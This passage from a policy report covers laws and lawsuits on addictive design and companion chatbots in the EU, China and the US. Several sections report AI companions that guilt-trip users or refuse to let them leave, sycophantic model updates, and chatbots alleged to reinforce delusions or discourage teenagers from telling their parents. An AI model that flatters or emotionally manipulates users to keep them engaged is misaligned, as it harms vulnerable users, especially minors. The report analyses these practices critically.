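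The Commission could investigate the most widespread breaches itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, which is a short time for businesses across Europe to redesign their websites and apps.

### Addiction, dependence and off switches

Both proposals also contain rules on addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would prohibit social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks and rewards that users lose if they don't return regularly.

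The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank whose funders include technology companies, argues that the idea of addictive design lacks clinical support. It has a point about the word "addictive", because the World Health Organization recognises gambling and gaming disorders but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media or chatbots. Someone may also spend three hours a day on an app because they like it, not because they are addicted.

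But lawmakers can regulate a product without a diagnosis, just as they can require a clear cancel button without one. The evidence of habit and weak self-control from Allcott and colleagues is a reasonable basis for requiring breaks or different defaults, but a weaker one for saying that a feature has made somebody ill. The Commission tends to blur this distinction when it describes brains on "autopilot".

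The problem is greater for companions because researchers do not agree on what dependence on one looks like. Kirk and colleagues' test is whether a person likes the chatbot less but is sadder when conversations end. That is useful for an experiment, but a court might find it odd, and it would exclude someone who adores a companion and has stopped seeing anyone else.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, instead objects that off switches rely on users to find the setting, understand it and keep using it even as the product encourages them to stay. The Commission's findings support this objection. TikTok's "not interested" button stopped working after a while, and users could easily dismiss Instagram's time limits. Protective defaults help more people because they also cover those who never open the settings.

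Switches and default settings also suit feeds better than companions. A platform can turn off autoplay without changing the videos, but a companion's warmth is part of everything it writes, and a user who wanted less of it would have to ask something they see as a friend to be colder. Regulators could reasonably begin with features that can be separated, such as unprompted messages and replies that discourage users from leaving.

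### China's rules on human-like AI

China has regulated dependence more directly. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have prohibited models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The final version, the Interim Measures, followed in April 2026 and took effect on July 15.

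The Chinese measures prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependence or addiction. Unlike Article 14 of the KIDS Act, they protect adults as well as children, and unlike the AI Act, they do not require significant harm for the ban to apply. They also ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors altogether. The Commission's proposal would allow a companion for a 16-year-old if it was unlikely to create dependence. Under the Chinese approach, the regulator does not have to decide when attachment becomes harmful, but some relationships that might help a lonely teenager are banned.

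The draft also prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This rule comes closer to regulating the training objective than anything in the European proposals. It would be easiest to enforce against a company that writes down its aims, as Chai does. But Chai could reply that it wanted people to enjoy themselves for longer and never aimed to make them dependent. Meta could defend its stated aim of improving engagement in the same way.

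The draft also required emotional companions to offer an easy way out and not obstruct users who wanted to leave, which would cover the replies in De Freitas's audit in which companions refused to let people go. Providers also had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. That limit is generous compared with XiaoIce's, whose designers ended sessions after 30 minutes. Someone who spread Character.AI's average of two hours a day over several sittings would never see the reminder.

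The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found signs of serious distress or addiction. Some monitoring of this kind is probably unavoidable, because a company cannot respond to dependence it has not noticed. But it would also give each company a record of which users are most attached, which would be very useful if the company wanted to sell them something.

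## American lawsuits, inquiries and state laws on companion AI, 2023 to 2026

Courts and state governments have done more than Congress to restrict companion AI. Many of their arguments come from lawsuits against social media companies, in which lawyers had found a way to treat software as a dangerous product.

### Suing over design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects tech companies from liability for what their users post. For decades it kept most claims about harm from social media away from juries. Lawyers got round it by suing over features the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In product law, a design is defective, roughly, if it creates a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative would have avoided. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Section 230 does not automatically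 block claims over design, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide a case of this kind. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. The jurors evidently did not accept the revealed-preference argument Zuckerberg had made to them, that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

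The jury had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, not whether it was the only cause. Meta and Google pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The verdict provides little evidence about the average user, but it is compatible with the small average effects in the Facebook experiments, since a product can harm a few people badly and most people hardly at all. The trial was a test case for about 2,000 similar lawsuits. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

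New Mexico's case against Meta produced more detailed findings. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. His August ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. It ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for repairing the damage (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

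Some of the evidence behind the ruling is weaker than the ruling suggests. An expert for the state estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. That estimate relied largely on a survey from a single year, adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, so it may partly reflect unhappy teenagers spending more time online. The evidence about Meta's intentions is stronger because much of it came from the company's own files, including a 2020 presentation that linked fewer notifications to less time spent.

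Biedscheid nevertheless declined to order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay. He thought that lawmakers should decide this, that changing Meta alone would unfairly help its competitors, and that an order might conflict with Section 230 and the right to free speech.

Biedscheid was less hesitant about chatbots. The ruling requires Meta to stop under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers did not use the chatbots as intended, but Biedscheid considered misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". That finding is not binding elsewhere, but it could matter in other cases because foreseeability is central to negligence and product claims. KANW (2026) reports that the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take months or years.

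### What Meta agreed to

On August 26, 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. How much it pays and how strictly it limits teenagers' use depend on its competitors. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) gives both sets of terms:

| | Meta alone | If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms |
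|---|---|---|
| Payment to the states | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours on Instagram and Facebook combined | 1 hour on each platform |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of these limits | 5 years | 10 years |

Meta has a reason to pay up to $4.9 billion more if its competitors accept limits too. A teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok instead, so Meta would lose less business if TikTok locked teenagers out too. This is close to the logic of Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which limits on use reduce the gains from making a product addictive.

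Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and again after 60 and 90 minutes in total, hide like counts, silence notifications during school hours and accept an independent auditor. Minnesota calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that a parent can lift it. Autoplay and the personalised feed seem to stay on unless teenagers turn them off, so Meta can still rank their feeds by predicted engagement.

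Meta will pay over ten years. Even if it pays the full $17.1 billion, the average annual payment will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The time limits may therefore affect its business more than the payments do.

The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether Meta had broken the law. The federal judge quickly approved it for 29 states (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). States that had sued in their own courts, such as Massachusetts, needed approval from those courts. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not listed as participants. Meta still faces lawsuits from individuals and school districts (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). In October it settled another private case due for trial in November (CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*).

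The summaries by Minnesota, California and Massachusetts do not mention AI characters. Time a teenager spends with a character on Instagram presumably counts towards the two-hour limit, but time with the same character on WhatsApp would not.

### The FTC asks companies about engagement

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about AI companions. It used a power to carry out wide-ranging studies that, according to its announcement, "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", so receiving an order is not an accusation.

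The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks for much of the information that outsiders lack. Each company must answer under oath, for the period since January 2022, and provide documents on:

- how it makes or plans to make money from each companion, including any link it has found between income and measures of engagement;
- monthly revenue by source and by users' age group, and monthly profit for each product;
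- plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors;
- features that were designed to have this effect, or had it anyway;
- how it trained and tested its products, what harms it looked for, and why it rejected any safety measures it had considered.

The question about features is well chosen because a company would have to report a change that prolonged conversations even if it had not intended that effect.

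The FTC also wants the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes users spend per day and per month, separately for each age group. Averages can hide the people most at risk. An average of two hours a day could mean that every user talks for two hours, or that 80% talk for 45 minutes and 20% for seven hours. The median and 95th percentile would both be two hours in the first case, but 45 minutes and seven hours in the second.

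The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet, but its similar study of social media and video services took almost four years. The final report may contain little about individual companies, because the FTC will publish confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form. Another weakness is that the FTC did not send orders to Luka or Chai, although Chai has openly trained its chatbots for longer conversations.

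In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Luka and Chai about sexual conversations with children, not about engagement, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed an FTC complaint against Luka, the developer of Replika. They alleged that Luka misrepresented research on the app's benefits and designed the companion to make users dependent. They also alleged that the companion sent intimate messages early in the relationship and offered paid upgrades at emotionally charged moments. Anyone can file such a complaint to request action, and the FTC does not seem to have announced a case against Luka.

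### The cases against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to a character on the company's app. Garcia alleged that the company had made its characters seem human to keep children talking, and had used their conversations to train its models. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

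Section 230 is a weaker defence for a chatbot than for a social media feed, because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI's case is slightly less clear-cut, since users write the characters' descriptions. Character.AI relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that the conversations were speech and that its users had a right to receive them.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could raise its users' rights but declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, leaving open whether it was protected. She allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of effective age checks, but not claims about the ideas that characters expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the app had caused Setzer's death, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are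 true and asks whether they would support a claim.

Conway's distinction between design and ideas is harder to apply to a companion than to a social media feed, because a companion uses words when it pleads with a user to stay.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Because the cases settled, no higher court reviewed the ruling and no jury heard the families' allegations about training.

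Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, becoming the first state to sue a companion AI company. It alleged that the company had put profit before children's safety, exposed them to harmful conversations and exploited their data. The bankruptcy complicates the case, because a state can usually continue a consumer protection suit against a bankrupt company but must collect any penalty through the bankruptcy court, alongside other creditors.

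### The states turn to OpenAI

Families had also begun suing OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that, to increase engagement, the company weakened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. Its complaint also names Sam Altman personally, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

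On October 14, 2026, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

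OpenAI responds that it has protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Those figures suggest that ChatGPT is a different kind of product from Character.AI. But the allegations concern the most attached teenagers, for whom the 95th percentile of daily use would be more informative than the average. Teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework can also confide in it.

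The states can cite OpenAI's admission that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used users' ratings in training, was sycophantic. The company has not admitted that it intended to make users dependent or that the update injured anyone. The states would still have to connect the training to particular harms or show that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Showing that it misled the public may be easier under consumer protection law.

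The cases have reached very different stages:

| Case | Main claim about engagement or design | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and Google | The apps were negligently designed and fed compulsive use | Jury agreed; Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta | Features designed for engagement harm teenagers | Judge agreed; appeal expected to take months or years |
| 47 states against Meta | Meta designed Instagram to addict children | Settled before a verdict |
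| Garcia against Character Technologies | Human-like characters kept children talking | Settled; only an early ruling |
| Kentucky against Character Technologies | The company put profit before children's safety | Alleged |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Agreeableness and simulated compassion increase trust and use | Alleged; OpenAI admits one sycophantic update |

No verdict in the table concerns how a company trained a companion.

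### What the state laws require

The first state laws on companion AI imposed duties that have little effect on how companies make money. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that a companion is not human. The law also requires them to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections against sexual content for users the company knows are minors.

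| Law | Disclosure | Crisis response | Limits on retention techniques | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from November 2025 | Reminders that the companion is not human | Detection and referral | None | Attorney general |
| California SB 243, from January 2026 | Notice that it is AI; break reminders for known minors every three hours | Published protocol and, from July 2027, annual reports | None | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
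| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Reminders, more frequent for minors | Published protocol | Several, for minors only | Attorney general and injured users |

The crisis duties could save lives, and they apply when a company's interest in continuing the conversation may be dangerous. The disclosure duties, like the similar rule in the EU's AI Act, probably do little about attachment.

Earlier drafts of SB 243 would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement. Slot machines give unpredictable rewards, and people keep playing partly because the next pull might pay out. The rule would have been easier to apply to Linky's random card draws than to conversation, where some replies are always more rewarding than others and almost any good question encourages another message. Lawmakers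 removed the provision, along with a requirement for independent audits, before the bill passed.

A second California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validation ahead of accuracy or safety, or optimise engagement at the expense of its safeguards. The bill came much closer than the first to regulating what companies train their models to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

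Washington's act, passed in spring 2026, instead lists techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. A companion for minors may not simulate loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, prompt them to return for emotional support, discourage breaks, or present purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. The ban on guilt covers some of the tactics in De Freitas's audit but might not cover the "one more thing" reply. Oregon passed a similar act the same spring.

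A 2025 Utah law restricts companies' ability to sell what users tell mental health chatbots or use it to target adverts. The law covers only a small part of the companion market, but it reduces what companies can earn from getting people to confide, without requiring anyone to decide which replies are manipulative.

### Free speech and a duty of care

Laws like Washington's are open to challenge because they restrict what a chatbot may say. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, a rule that depends on their content usually has to be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Washington's ban on "excessive praise" designed to create attachment could be hard to defend under that test. A company might reasonably ask how much praise is excessive, and a shy teenager might benefit from some of it.

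In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely let California's limits on personalised feeds for minors stand while a challenge continued, but blocked a rule on like counts because it singled out particular content. A year later, Meta accepted a ban on like counts for teenagers in its settlement. States may therefore be able to win restrictions in a settlement that they could not impose by law, though these apply only to the companies they sue and only while the agreement lasts.

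The free-speech argument is probably weakest where a company uses false statements to sell something. A companion's claim that it will suffer unless the user buys a subscription resembles misleading advertising. Limits on notifications, data sales and payments are also easier to defend than limits on conversation. A rule against using conversation length to train companions would fall between these in difficulty, because it would regulate how a company builds its product but also affect the product's replies.

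Some lawyers and campaigners would prefer a general duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It would cover new techniques, and it would not matter whether they came from a system prompt, a reward model or an A/B test. American judges sometimes describe such a duty with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge:

**a precaution is required if B < P × L**

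B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that dropping clingy goodbyes would cost a company with 2 million users $200,000 a year, and that a serious injury counts as a loss of $1 million. The company should drop them if they cause more than one such injury per 10 million users a year, so even a tiny risk of severe harm can justify a cheap precaution.

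Nobody knows P, and no experiment could detect an effect that rare, so a court would have to rely on the injured person's chat logs and on experts who disagree about them. A company could also respond to an uncertain duty by refusing to discuss anything distressing, which would leave some lonely users worse off. Legislators could reduce both problems by combining a general duty with a few specific rules, and by requiring large companies to measure what happens to their heaviest users. The FTC has already ordered seven companies to provide part of that information.
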